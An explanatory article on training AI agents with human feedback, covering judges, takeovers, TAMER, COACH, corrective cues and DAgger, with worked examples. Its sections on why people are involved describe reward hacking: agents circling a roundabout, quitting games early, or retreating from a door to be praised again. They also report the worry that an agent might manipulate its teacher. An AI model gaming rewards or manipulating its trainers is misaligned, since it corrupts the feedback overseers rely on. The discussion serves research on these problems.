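# Training AI agents with human feedback and participation

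## What does it mean to train an AI agent with a person in the loop?

An AI agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, and then observes the result. Training one with a person in the loop means using someone's judgements or actions, given while the agent is still acting and learning, to change how it acts later. The person may press a key to mark a move as good or bad, take the controls when the agent is about to make a mistake, or work alongside it on a task. Researchers have done this with simulated cars, robots, video games and, more recently, agents built on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots).

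*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) places human input during the learning process, where it can produce repeated adjustments. For robots, *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues) sets four minimal conditions: at least one robot interacts with at least one person; the robot gets better at some task because of that interaction; the person's actions influence the robot's behaviour; and the robot's actions influence the person's input. The last condition means that the agent's own behaviour partly determines which lessons it gets. For example, a person who sees a car drift towards the kerb grabs the wheel because of the drift.

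Labelling a dataset in advance therefore falls outside the subject. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a robot with a sentiment classifier, a program that guesses whether a remark is friendly or hostile. People are teaching the robot if the classifier learns during the conversation from what they say in response to the robot's actions, but not if engineers trained the classifier beforehand and the robot merely uses it.

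Approving the actions of a finished system falls outside as well. A person who approves each purchase a shopping agent proposes controls what is bought, but the approvals don't change what the agent proposes later. Some authors do group such oversight with training. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers any arrangement in which people give a language-model agent information, feedback or control while it works, whether or not the agent learns from it. That includes typing in a password the agent lacks.

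### A car learning to drive

A car that has to reach a destination in a driving simulator can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments of this sort, in which a person watches the car learn and can step in.

At each instant the car is in a situation $s$ (papers say "state"), which consists of its position, its speed, and the road and traffic around it. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a slight left turn with a little throttle, and the simulator returns the next situation, $s'$. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and all training, with or without people, works by changing that policy.

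Reinforcement learning changes it by trial and error against a number. After each step the agent receives a reward, perhaps +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the training looks for the policy that collects the largest total over time. The total usually discounts the future: a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward a little for every step that the agent has to wait for it. To choose well, the car needs an estimate of how much reward will follow if it takes a given action in a given situation. That estimate is the action value, or Q-value, and Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives the standard definition:

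$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \big]$$

The formula gives the average total reward when the agent starts in situation $s$, takes action $a$, and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. The total is the sum of the rewards $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on, each discounted for its delay, and the average (the $\mathbb{E}$) is over all the ways things might go.

The agent cannot look up this average, so it builds an estimate from experience. Many algorithms aim straight at the value of acting as well as possible, and use the update

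$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose the car turns left at a junction, gets no reward, and reaches a road where the best next action has an estimated value of 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate for the left turn is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Over many such updates, value spreads back from the destination to the decisions that lead there. In practice, a neural network produces the estimates, and each update moves them only slightly towards the new figure. The learner also stores its past steps in a replay buffer and samples from it repeatedly, so one near miss can inform many updates.

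Imitation learning does not use a reward. A person performs the task while a computer records the action they take in each situation. The agent learns from this record, called a demonstration, to take the same actions in the same situations. In behavioural cloning, the simplest version, the agent trains on a fixed set of demonstrations without ever observing the consequences of its own actions.

Cloning needs much less data than trial and error, but the agent's own errors can lead it into situations that its training data do not contain. This well-known problem is called distribution shift. For example, if a cloned car runs slightly wide on a bend, it has few examples of how to get back, because good drivers rarely run wide. It then drifts further and ends up somewhere the data do not cover at all. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025),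 which uses the statistical term "covariate shift", describes an interactive remedy. The robot first learns by cloning, then acts while a person corrects its errors as they happen. The new data come from the situations where this particular agent goes wrong, which no one could have listed in advance.

### Judge, supervisor, partner

Whatever the algorithm, training repeats a cycle in which the agent acts, the computer records what happened, and an update changes the policy. A person's contribution depends on where in the cycle they take part.

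A judge rates the agent's actions but doesn't control them. If the agent drives a car into a bend too fast, the person presses the key for "bad", and the rating is recorded with that step. The rating is then used to update the policy, often in place of a programmed reward. Judges don't need to be able to do the task themselves. Peng and colleagues mention a simulated six-legged robot that no person could control by setting the exact torque at every joint, though people can still compare two of its attempts and pick the better one. The drawback is that the rating comes after the action, so a judge can penalize a crash but cannot prevent it.

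A human supervisor can take over while the agent is acting, which many papers call an "intervention". In the set-up of Peng and colleagues, the person holds down a button and drives, and the simulator carries out the person's action instead of the agent's. Steps that the agent drove unaided go into one buffer. Steps under human control go into another, which stores both what the person did and what the agent would have done. Each takeover therefore provides a demonstration and also signals that the person disapproved of the agent's driving. Peng and colleagues also learn from the stretches without a takeover, assuming that a person who did not step in was satisfied. That assumption is generous, because someone who has watched a car drive itself for an hour may have stopped paying close attention.

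A partner does part of the task. For example, the person might drive a second car that meets the agent's car at a one-lane bridge both have to cross. The person doesn't score the agent or touch its controls. Their driving is part of the situation the agent faces, and it affects the policy through the outcome. If both cars wait, or both go, the result is bad, and the update penalizes whatever the agent did. The agent learns partly about bridges and partly about this driver. Partnership is at the edge of the field as Baraka and colleagues define it, because they assume that the person is mainly a teacher and the robot mainly a learner, and they leave the study of how people and robots might teach each other to future work.

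Other papers classify human involvement differently. *SHARPIE* (2025), a software framework for experiments with people and learning agents, offers eight example set-ups, in which people serve as annotators, teachers, controllers and collaborators, and also as "task specifiers" and as "stakeholders" whose priorities the agent has to learn. Peng and colleagues instead distinguish active involvement, in which the person can step in at any moment on their own judgement, from passive involvement, in which the person only rates behaviour or answers the agent's requests for help. By this definition, most people who judge an agent's behaviour are passively involved, even when judging takes a lot of effort.

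### Why involve people at all

One reason to train an agent with a person in the loop is that rewards are hard to write down. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what reward would suit a household robot or a car in busy city traffic, and it is hard to think of a formula for either.

Even a sensible reward can cause trouble. A reward of +1 on arrival describes the goal correctly, but a beginner that never arrives never receives it and so has nothing to learn from. The designer therefore adds smaller rewards along the way, such as for distance covered, but the car may then be able to collect them by circling a roundabout. Kaufmann and colleagues cite real cases of this problem, called reward hacking, in which agents gathered intermediate rewards without reaching the goal or quit a game early to escape negative ones. It is usually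 easier to recognise bad behaviour than to write a rule that excludes it. A person who saw the car circling the roundabout would mark it down at once, and would not need to have foreseen it.

Researchers disagree about how far this solves the problem. An agent that learns from approval has an incentive to get it by any means, so it could exploit weaknesses in the person instead of loopholes in the formula. Kaufmann and colleagues report the worry that such an agent might manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or might take advantage of people's mistakes in judgment.

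The other reason is that trial and error is slow and can do harm outside a simulator. An untrained policy is close to random, and a real car that steers at random will crash. Crashes in a simulator do no damage, but as Retzlaff and colleagues point out, a simulation always leaves out some part of the real world, so a policy that works there may fail on the road, and practice on real machines is expensive. A supervisor who takes over can prevent a crash and show the agent what to do at the same time. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes takeovers as a way to turn random exploration into structured data collection.

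There is some evidence that involving a person speeds up training. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports faster training and higher performance with a person involved in a simplified drone task, though a single simplified task is limited evidence. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in four environments when they compared their method with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, their learning curves count steps in the environment, and a person had to be present for those steps, so an agent that learns in fewer steps can still take up more of a person's time.

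These two reasons apply to some roles more than others. Judges help with the reward problem but do little about crashes. Supervisors help with both if they can do the task. A partner is included for a different reason, because some tasks involve people and an agent that has only practised alone has no experience of how people act.

### How the field developed, and what it calls itself

Baraka and colleagues trace robots that learn from people back to programming by demonstration, in which a person shows the robot what to do instead of writing code for it. In the 2000s, researchers began to let people reward or advise learning agents directly. Retzlaff and colleagues count a 2006 system by Thomaz and Breazeal among the earliest work on interactive reinforcement learning. Its human trainers gave positive or negative feedback on the agent's behaviour and on particular objects in the task. In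 TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced late in that decade, a person watched the agent and signalled approval or disapproval, and the agent chose its actions to earn approval. In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours, which led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now familiar from chatbots. Interactive machine learning developed in parallel and concerned ordinary software. In *Power to the People* (2014), Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues observed that skilled practitioners did nearly all the work of building a learning system, while the people who would use it and knew the subject had little part.

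Researchers disagree about how much to involve people. Zou and colleagues argue that language-model agents are still too unreliable to work alone on many real tasks, and that people should stay involved. Liu et al. call human takeovers a prominent strategy for robots that learn in the real world, but constant supervision is tiring and expensive, so their own method, AutoSERL, aims to provide the benefit of corrections with no person present. Baraka and colleagues fear that enthusiasm for huge datasets collected in advance will push interactive learning aside before anyone has explored it properly.

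Researchers have never agreed on a name for this kind of training. Retzlaff and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning" and argue that all reinforcement learning deserves the label, since people define the problem, guide the learning, evaluate the result and decide how to deploy it. In the narrower sense, the term covers only guidance during learning. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, use "interactive imitation learning" for feedback that a person gives occasionally while the robot is running. Welte and Rayyes note that other papers call the same thing "human-in-the-loop", and specify that "interactive" refers to the person, because every agent that learns by trial and error interacts with its environment. Li prefers "collaborative reinforcement learning" and draws on decades of research on how people and machines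 share work.

Of these terms, RLHF varies most in meaning. Many people use it for one procedure, in which an agent trains against a learned model of human comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues define it broadly enough to include corrections and advice about actions, but their survey covers only methods in which the agent never has to wait for a person and the person doesn't have to be present all the time.

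## What kinds of feedback can a person give, and how does an agent learn from approval?

A person can teach an agent by rating it, taking over from it, picking the better of two attempts, calling out "more to the left", hitting a stop button, writing an instruction, or correcting the agent's draft. People also give feedback without meaning to. A passenger who winces when the car brakes late has in effect rated the braking. These signals differ in how much information they carry and how much skill and time they require from the person. Before a learning algorithm can use any signal, its designer has to make some assumption about why the person gave it.

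| Signal | Information it carries | Skill and time it asks for | What the learner must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or disapproval | Whether recent behaviour was good, but not what would have been better | Recognising good behaviour; one keypress at a time, often hundreds in all | The press refers to the last few moments, and the person's standard is fixed or shifts in a known way |
| Comparison of two behaviours | Which attempt is better, but not by how much | Recognising the better attempt; time to watch both | The person usually picks the attempt that suits their goal better |
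| Demonstration | A whole sequence of suitable actions | Doing the task well, often with special controls; as long as the task takes | The person did nearly the best they could have done |
| Relative correction ("more to the left") | A direction in which to change the action | Knowing which way is better, without knowing the exact action; seconds per answer | A step in that direction improves the result |
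| Takeover | That the agent's action was unacceptable, and what to do instead | Doing the task and reacting fast; constant attention | The person steps in at the right moments and acts better than the agent |
| Stop | That halting was better than whatever came next | Spotting trouble early; constant attention, then one press | The person foresaw what the agent was about to do |
| Spoken or written instruction | A condition that many different behaviours can meet | Putting a wish into words; seconds | The agent links the words to the right behaviours |
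| Edits to the agent's work | A better version, and where the faults lay | Being able to do the work; time to read and repair it | The changes are improvements, and the person accepts whatever they left alone |
| Unintended signals, such as a facial expression | A hint of pleasure or displeasure | No skill and no extra time, though the agent needs a camera or other sensor | The person is reacting to the agent and not to something else |

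Feedback that is easy to give tends to carry little information. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes yes-or-no ratings as fast and easy to give, but training needs more of them because each one is coarse. How quickly people can give feedback also depends on the interface. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared simulated robots' behaviour for 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. One showed the usual pairs, and the other let them compare whole groups of behaviours. The group interface yielded 86.7% more preferences in the same time. It also produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, which is too few for statistical significance.

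Instructions can apply more widely than most of the other signals. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates feedback on a specific behaviour from feedback on a feature that many behaviours share. "Keep away from the kerb" applies wherever there is a kerb, while a press of the "bad" key applies to one moment on one road. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds preferences between features to its list of six basic types, so a person could, for example, say they generally prefer smoothness to speed without having watched a drive.

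### One model for all the signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to interpret most of the table. The person has a reward in mind that the agent cannot observe. Whatever they do, they are choosing from a set of options, and they choose an option more often when it scores higher under that hidden reward. To apply this to a new signal, a designer has to specify what the options were and which behaviour of the agent each option stands for. The probability that the person chooses option $c$ is then

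$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $r$ is its score under the hidden reward. The sum in the denominator runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring option.

Suppose a passenger watches recordings of two drives, one smooth and one fast, and picks the one they prefer. Their hidden reward is 2 for the smooth drive and 1 for the fast one. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that they pick the smooth drive is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or about 0.73. A more reliable passenger, with $\beta = 3$, picks it 95% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0, the passenger picks at random, so the choice gives no information about their reward.

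The agent has to reverse this calculation and infer the reward from the choice. Suppose the passenger either scores the drives as above or prefers speed and has the scores reversed, and the agent at first considers both equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, a single choice of the smooth drive raises the probability of the first kind of passenger from 50% to 73%, and a second such choice raises it to 88%. In practice there are too many possible rewards to list, so researchers use approximations, such as fitting one neural network to all the choices.

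In a comparison, the options are easy to identify because both are on the screen. With a stop button, the person can press it or do nothing. Jeon and colleagues treat a press as choosing the path the robot has followed so far, after which it stays where it is, and doing nothing as choosing the path it was about to follow. A press is then a comparison between those two paths, and the robot can learn from it to avoid paths like the one it was about to follow. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown, so it usually rules out more possible reward functions than a comparison does.

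The same reasoning helps with language. A robot that never moves has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Even the state of a room can count as a choice. If a spotless carpet lies beside a paved path to the same place, people have presumably been walking around the carpet, and a robot should do the same.

Different signals can also be combined by multiplying their probabilities, if the signals are independent of each other given the reward. Jeon and colleagues ran experiments in which the robot requested whichever kind of feedback was most informative. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. They also point out that a person's choice of signal is informative, since someone who switches the robot off has decided not to correct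 it.

The weak point is the set of options the person is assumed to be choosing from. When the options aren't shown on a screen, the designer has to guess them, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward. For example, a person may stop a robot because the phone rang, not because the robot did something wrong. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a mistaken model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

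Approval is a good test of the idea, because it is probably wrong to interpret it in the obvious way, as a reward of +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad" that the agent should maximize. Agents that do this tend to hack the reward, like the car circling the roundabout. For example, an agent might step back from a door to earn praise for approaching it again. The two best-known methods for learning from approval both avoid treating it as an ordinary reward, but they make different assumptions about what the person means by it.

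### Approval as a score to predict

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) describe how TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns from approval. Their main argument is that an attentive person has already considered an action's likely consequences when judging it. For example, someone who watches a car accelerate towards a bend disapproves before anything has gone wrong because they expect a crash. The agent therefore doesn't need to pass value back from the crash to the acceleration, as Q-learning does. It can treat the feedback as a label on what it has just done and learn to predict such labels.

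TAMER assumes a function $H(s,a)$, the signal that this person would give for action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent learns an estimate, $\hat H$, and in each situation takes the action with the highest estimate. It uses no programmed reward and ignores later approval, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. (A later variant, VI-TAMER, sets $\gamma$ close to 1 and seeks the largest total approval over time. It appears in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a case study of facial expressions as the signal.)

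The difficulty is timing. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so in a fast task the agent has taken several more steps by the time the signal arrives. Knox and Stone assume that the person had one step in mind. They give each recent step $t$ a credit $c_t$, which is the probability that it was the intended one, given an assumed spread of reaction times. The credits add up to 1. With a simple linear model, the update is

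$$\bar f = \sum_t c_t f_t, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w\cdot \bar f\,\big)\,\bar f$$

The vector $f_t$ describes the situation and action at step $t$, and the weights $w$ turn this description into a predicted signal. The signal the person gave is $h$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The computer predicts the signal from a blend of recent steps, measures the error, and adjusts the weights in proportion to each step's share of the credit.

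In this example, a car chooses an action every 0.15 seconds, and a person takes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. The person presses "bad", so $h = -1$. The latest step is too recent to have caused the press and gets no credit. The step before it overlaps a quarter of the reaction window and gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The car was accelerating towards a bend in those two older steps and was already braking in the step that gets 0.25.

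Suppose the current estimate is 0.4 for accelerating towards the bend and 0 for braking in it. The predicted signal is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, so the error is −1.3. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the estimate for accelerating drops by 0.2 × 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.195, to 0.205. The estimate for braking drops by 0.065, although the person probably approved of the braking, and it will take later signals to correct that. If coasting towards the bend has an estimate of 0.3, the car will coast next time. Knox and Stone found that agents could explore enough this way while always taking the top-scoring action, because disapproval eventually lowers a bad action's estimate below that of the next-best action, which the agent then tries.

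When the person presses nothing, the weights stay as they are. The person may be looking elsewhere, or may be satisfied and have left.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. According to Knox and Stone's published instructions, practice took about 10 minutes and the real session about 15. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. One of the better algorithms that learned without a teacher cleared 5 lines by then and needed 120 games to reach 50. But programs that searched directly over whole policies eventually did far better, and one cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

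The second task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. The 19 trainers' agents did better at first than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that Knox and Stone had tuned for the length of the session, but the algorithm caught up after about five attempts. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the algorithm. The four trainers without a background in computer science did as well as the other 15, or slightly better.

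These agents worked from hand-designed features of the game. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network so that an agent could learn from raw images, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Two screen images contain 51,200 pixel values, far too many to learn about from a few hundred keypresses, so the researchers first trained part of the network, without any feedback, to compress the images into 100 numbers. They also kept every feedback signal in a replay buffer, and the network updated from it every 10 steps, although a trainer pressed a key only about once every 25.

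Deep TAMER also changes how the credit works. The original rule compares the signal with one blended prediction. Deep TAMER compares it with the prediction for each recent step separately and weights each squared error by that step's credit:

$$\text{loss} = c_t\,\big(\hat H(s_t,a_t) - h\big)^2$$

A wide window of up to four seconds for the trainers' assumed reaction time worked better than a narrower one, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell, which happened two to four seconds after the throw they were judging.

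Nine trainers each had 15 minutes to train an agent. After seven minutes the average agent outscored the average trainer, and after 15 it outscored a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents ended up bowling better than their own trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and neither did two leading deep reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time, even with 50 to 100 million steps of practice. Warnell and colleagues suggest that approval has an advantage over demonstration in tasks that are hard to do but easy to judge. Bowling fits this explanation, but it is the only game they tried, and each trainer's own score came from just two games.

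Later systems use the learned judge differently. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a framework called GUIDE, in which a person continuously adjusts a rating between −1 and 1 while watching the agent. GUIDE adds this rating to a programmed reward given at the end of the task, and also stores it to train a model that predicts the person's ratings. When the person leaves, the model supplies the ratings and training continues.

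### Approval relative to what the agent usually does

TAMER works best if trainers always mean the same thing by "good". Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but they hadn't tested this. Other researchers had noticed that trainers give less praise as training goes on, which could be because their standards rise or because they get tired.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and "do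 nothing" in the middle.

The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the detour, whatever feedback it had received. Every participant therefore saw the same first step from the same place in that round, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

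| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (now improving) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (now getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from both other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Individual ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation above 20 points in every group, and the account of the experiment omits the number of participants. Fatigue can't explain the result, since everyone had watched the same number of rounds.

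MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that approval resembles a quantity that reinforcement learning already had a name for, the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average value of situation $s$ if the agent acts as it usually does, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose that on the approach to a bend, accelerating has a value of 0.1, coasting 0.6 and braking 0.9. For a car that nearly always accelerates, coasting has an advantage of about +0.5. Once the car has learned to brake nearly every time, coasting has an advantage of about −0.3. A good teacher would praise coasting in the first case and criticise it in the second, as animal trainers do when they reward rough approximations early on and demand more later. The advantage of braking also shrinks towards zero as braking becomes routine,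 so the trainer can stop praising it.

The dog experiment only partly supports this. For a dog that always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet people still punished the dog for it. They seem to have judged the dog against the goal as well as its own habits.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on the idea is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Actor-critic algorithms have two parts: a policy (the actor), and a learned estimate (the critic) that scores each step as better or worse than expected. COACH removes the critic and uses the person's signal $f$ in its place. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\pi(s,a)$ for the probability that it chooses $a$ in $s$, the update is

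$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. Approval moves the parameters in this direction, and disapproval moves them the opposite way. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ gives rare actions a larger update to make up for how seldom they occur.

Suppose the car accelerates towards bends with probability 0.8 and coasts with probability 0.2, and the policy computes these probabilities by applying a softmax to the actions' preference scores. The car coasts and the person presses "good", so $f = +1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the update raises the preference score for coasting by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 and lowers the score for accelerating by the same amount. The probability of coasting rises from 0.20 to 0.36. If it had already been 0.90, the same feedback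 would have raised it only to 0.91.

In COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action, whereas TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback, so praise that is weaker than predicted can make a behaviour less likely. Suppose a trainer uses a burst of rapid presses, adding up to 4, to praise a robot for staying still, and $\hat H$ learns to predict 4. If the trainer later praises the same behaviour with a single press, TAMER compares 1 with the expected 4 and lowers the estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this on a real robot, which they trained with TAMER to stay where it was whenever it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

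The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave signals of +1, −1 or +4 with a games controller. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applied each signal to what the robot did six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. It also kept a fading record of earlier steps, called an eligibility trace, so that a signal could affect more than one decision. A step's influence halved in under half a second for +1 and −1 but took almost four minutes to halve for +4, so the trainer could use +4 to reward a long sequence as a whole.

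With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer used a technique from animal training. He or she first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not this one or another that combined two separately trained skills. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how COACH worked, and the paper describes the results without measurements. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what a skilled user can do with COACH than of what a first-time user would achieve.

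Whether COACH converges also depends on how the person behaves. The proof covers feedback that on average equals the advantage, apart from an adjustment that is the same for every action. To give exactly this feedback, a trainer would need to know the agent's policy, but in practice they estimate it by watching the agent. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analysed three kinds of feedback that a trainer might plausibly give, based on the policy, reward or advantage, and found that COACH can end up with a poor policy under each. It also proposed E-COACH, which learns in episodes, and proved that this version converges in all three cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

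### Saying which way to change

With approval, on either interpretation, the agent has to discover for itself what would have been better. A relative correction such as "more to the left" narrows the search by ruling out everything to the right. An earlier method for this kind of feedback, also called COACH, requires the person to be present for every correction. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes it as changing the policy directly each time the person gives a signal, and using a prediction of the person's feedback to decide how large the change should be.

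Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a network to take over the correcting. First an agent acts at random, and for each action a person answers one question: is this direction fine, or should it turn clockwise or anticlockwise? The network, $\phi$, learns to predict the answer as a small change to the action, of a size that the researchers fix in advance. When the agent later proposes an action $a_0$, the network adjusts it repeatedly:

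$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$$

The adjustments stop when they become very small or reach a set limit. If each one is about 20° and the robot's first choice is 50° off, the network turns it by 20°, then another 20°, then a little more. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs at the same time. In every second episode, up to a cut-off, the agent carries out the adjusted actions, and the results go into its replay buffer. This lets the agent learn from successes it would rarely have reached by chance.

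Schiavi and colleagues tested this on simulated billiards, where the agent chose the direction of each shot, and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal 5 to 15 metres away without a collision. Agents received a reward only for potting a ball or reaching the goal, and a penalty for collisions. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the number of training steps by about a third, and good-or-bad ratings needed five times as many labels for the same gain. In the walking task, reinforcement learning failed on its own but worked with 350 to 500 corrections, or almost ten times as many ratings. Demonstrations did about as well as corrections in billiards and much better in the walking task, where 50 to 100 of them were enough. Schiavi and colleagues attribute this to the walking task itself, where simply heading for the goal works well and is easy to copy.

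The same network can repair an existing policy. Rotating the walking robot's distance sensor by 15° cut its success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections brought it back to 82%. Another 500 or so taught the robot to pass obstacles on the user's preferred side, and it did so 96% of the time with no loss of success. Corrections did not help with larger changes. In a building with doorways and narrow corridors, unlike anything in training, the original policy succeeded 68% of the time. Corrections within a limit of 60° left the rate at 65%, and with the limit raised to 180°, it fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%.

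The five- and tenfold savings hold for an idealised judge, because a program supplied the labels in all of these simulations. In the comparison with ratings, the program approved any action within a fixed angle of the right one, an absolute standard that people didn't apply to the virtual dog. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people also often gave different ratings to recordings that the programmed reward scored about the same, which simulated raters did not do.

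For the final test, Schiavi and colleagues gave the corrections themselves. They collected 500 labels in just under 40 minutes, or nearly five seconds per label. They trained the walking policy in simulation and put it on a real robot, which crossed several obstacle courses with a few minor scrapes. The trainers in Deep TAMER gave about 1,000 ratings in 15 minutes, or roughly one a second. The tasks and interfaces are too different for an exact comparison, but the difference in speed suggests that corrections save much less of a person's time than the label counts imply.

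## How does an agent learn from a person who takes over the controls?

A person who takes over the controls gives the agent an exact action in the situation where it was going wrong, while a correction such as "more to the left" gives only a direction. The simplest way for the agent to learn from a takeover is to imitate the person's actions. Later methods also learn from the action the person overruled, or from when the person stepped in.

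### Labelling the situations the agent reaches

The methods in this family descend from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which nobody takes over. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed it as a remedy for distribution shift. In a driving task, an expert drives in the first round and the agent learns to imitate the recording. In every later round the agent drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reached. The agent then retrains on all the data so far. If the car runs wide on a bend in round two, the data for round three include that position and the steering that would bring the car back. The expert can also drive part of the time in the early rounds, so that an unskilled agent doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better driver would never reach.

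Ross and colleagues compared the two approaches with a pair of bounds. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is a complete failure. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. If a clone departs from the expert's action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

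One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities to make a mistake. The other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil, because afterwards the clone may be somewhere its data don't cover. In some tasks the extra cost really does grow this fast. The bound for the best policy that DAgger produces is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the situations collected over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a remainder that doesn't grow with the length of the task. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert chooses the actions from then on.

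On a drive of 200 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the clone's extra penalty can reach 200² × 0.001 = 40, equal to a fifth of the number of steps. If an expert could always recover from a wrong action with a penalty of no more than 5, the figure for DAgger would be 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1, plus the remainder. On a drive twice as long, the clone's figure rises to 160 and DAgger's to 2, plus the remainder.

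The linear bound loses its advantage if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when the car goes over a cliff, because $u$ is then as large as $T$. The number of rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The proof requires a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which neural networks don't have. $\epsilon_N$ may well be larger than $\epsilon$, because the agent has to match the expert in odd situations as well as ordinary ones.

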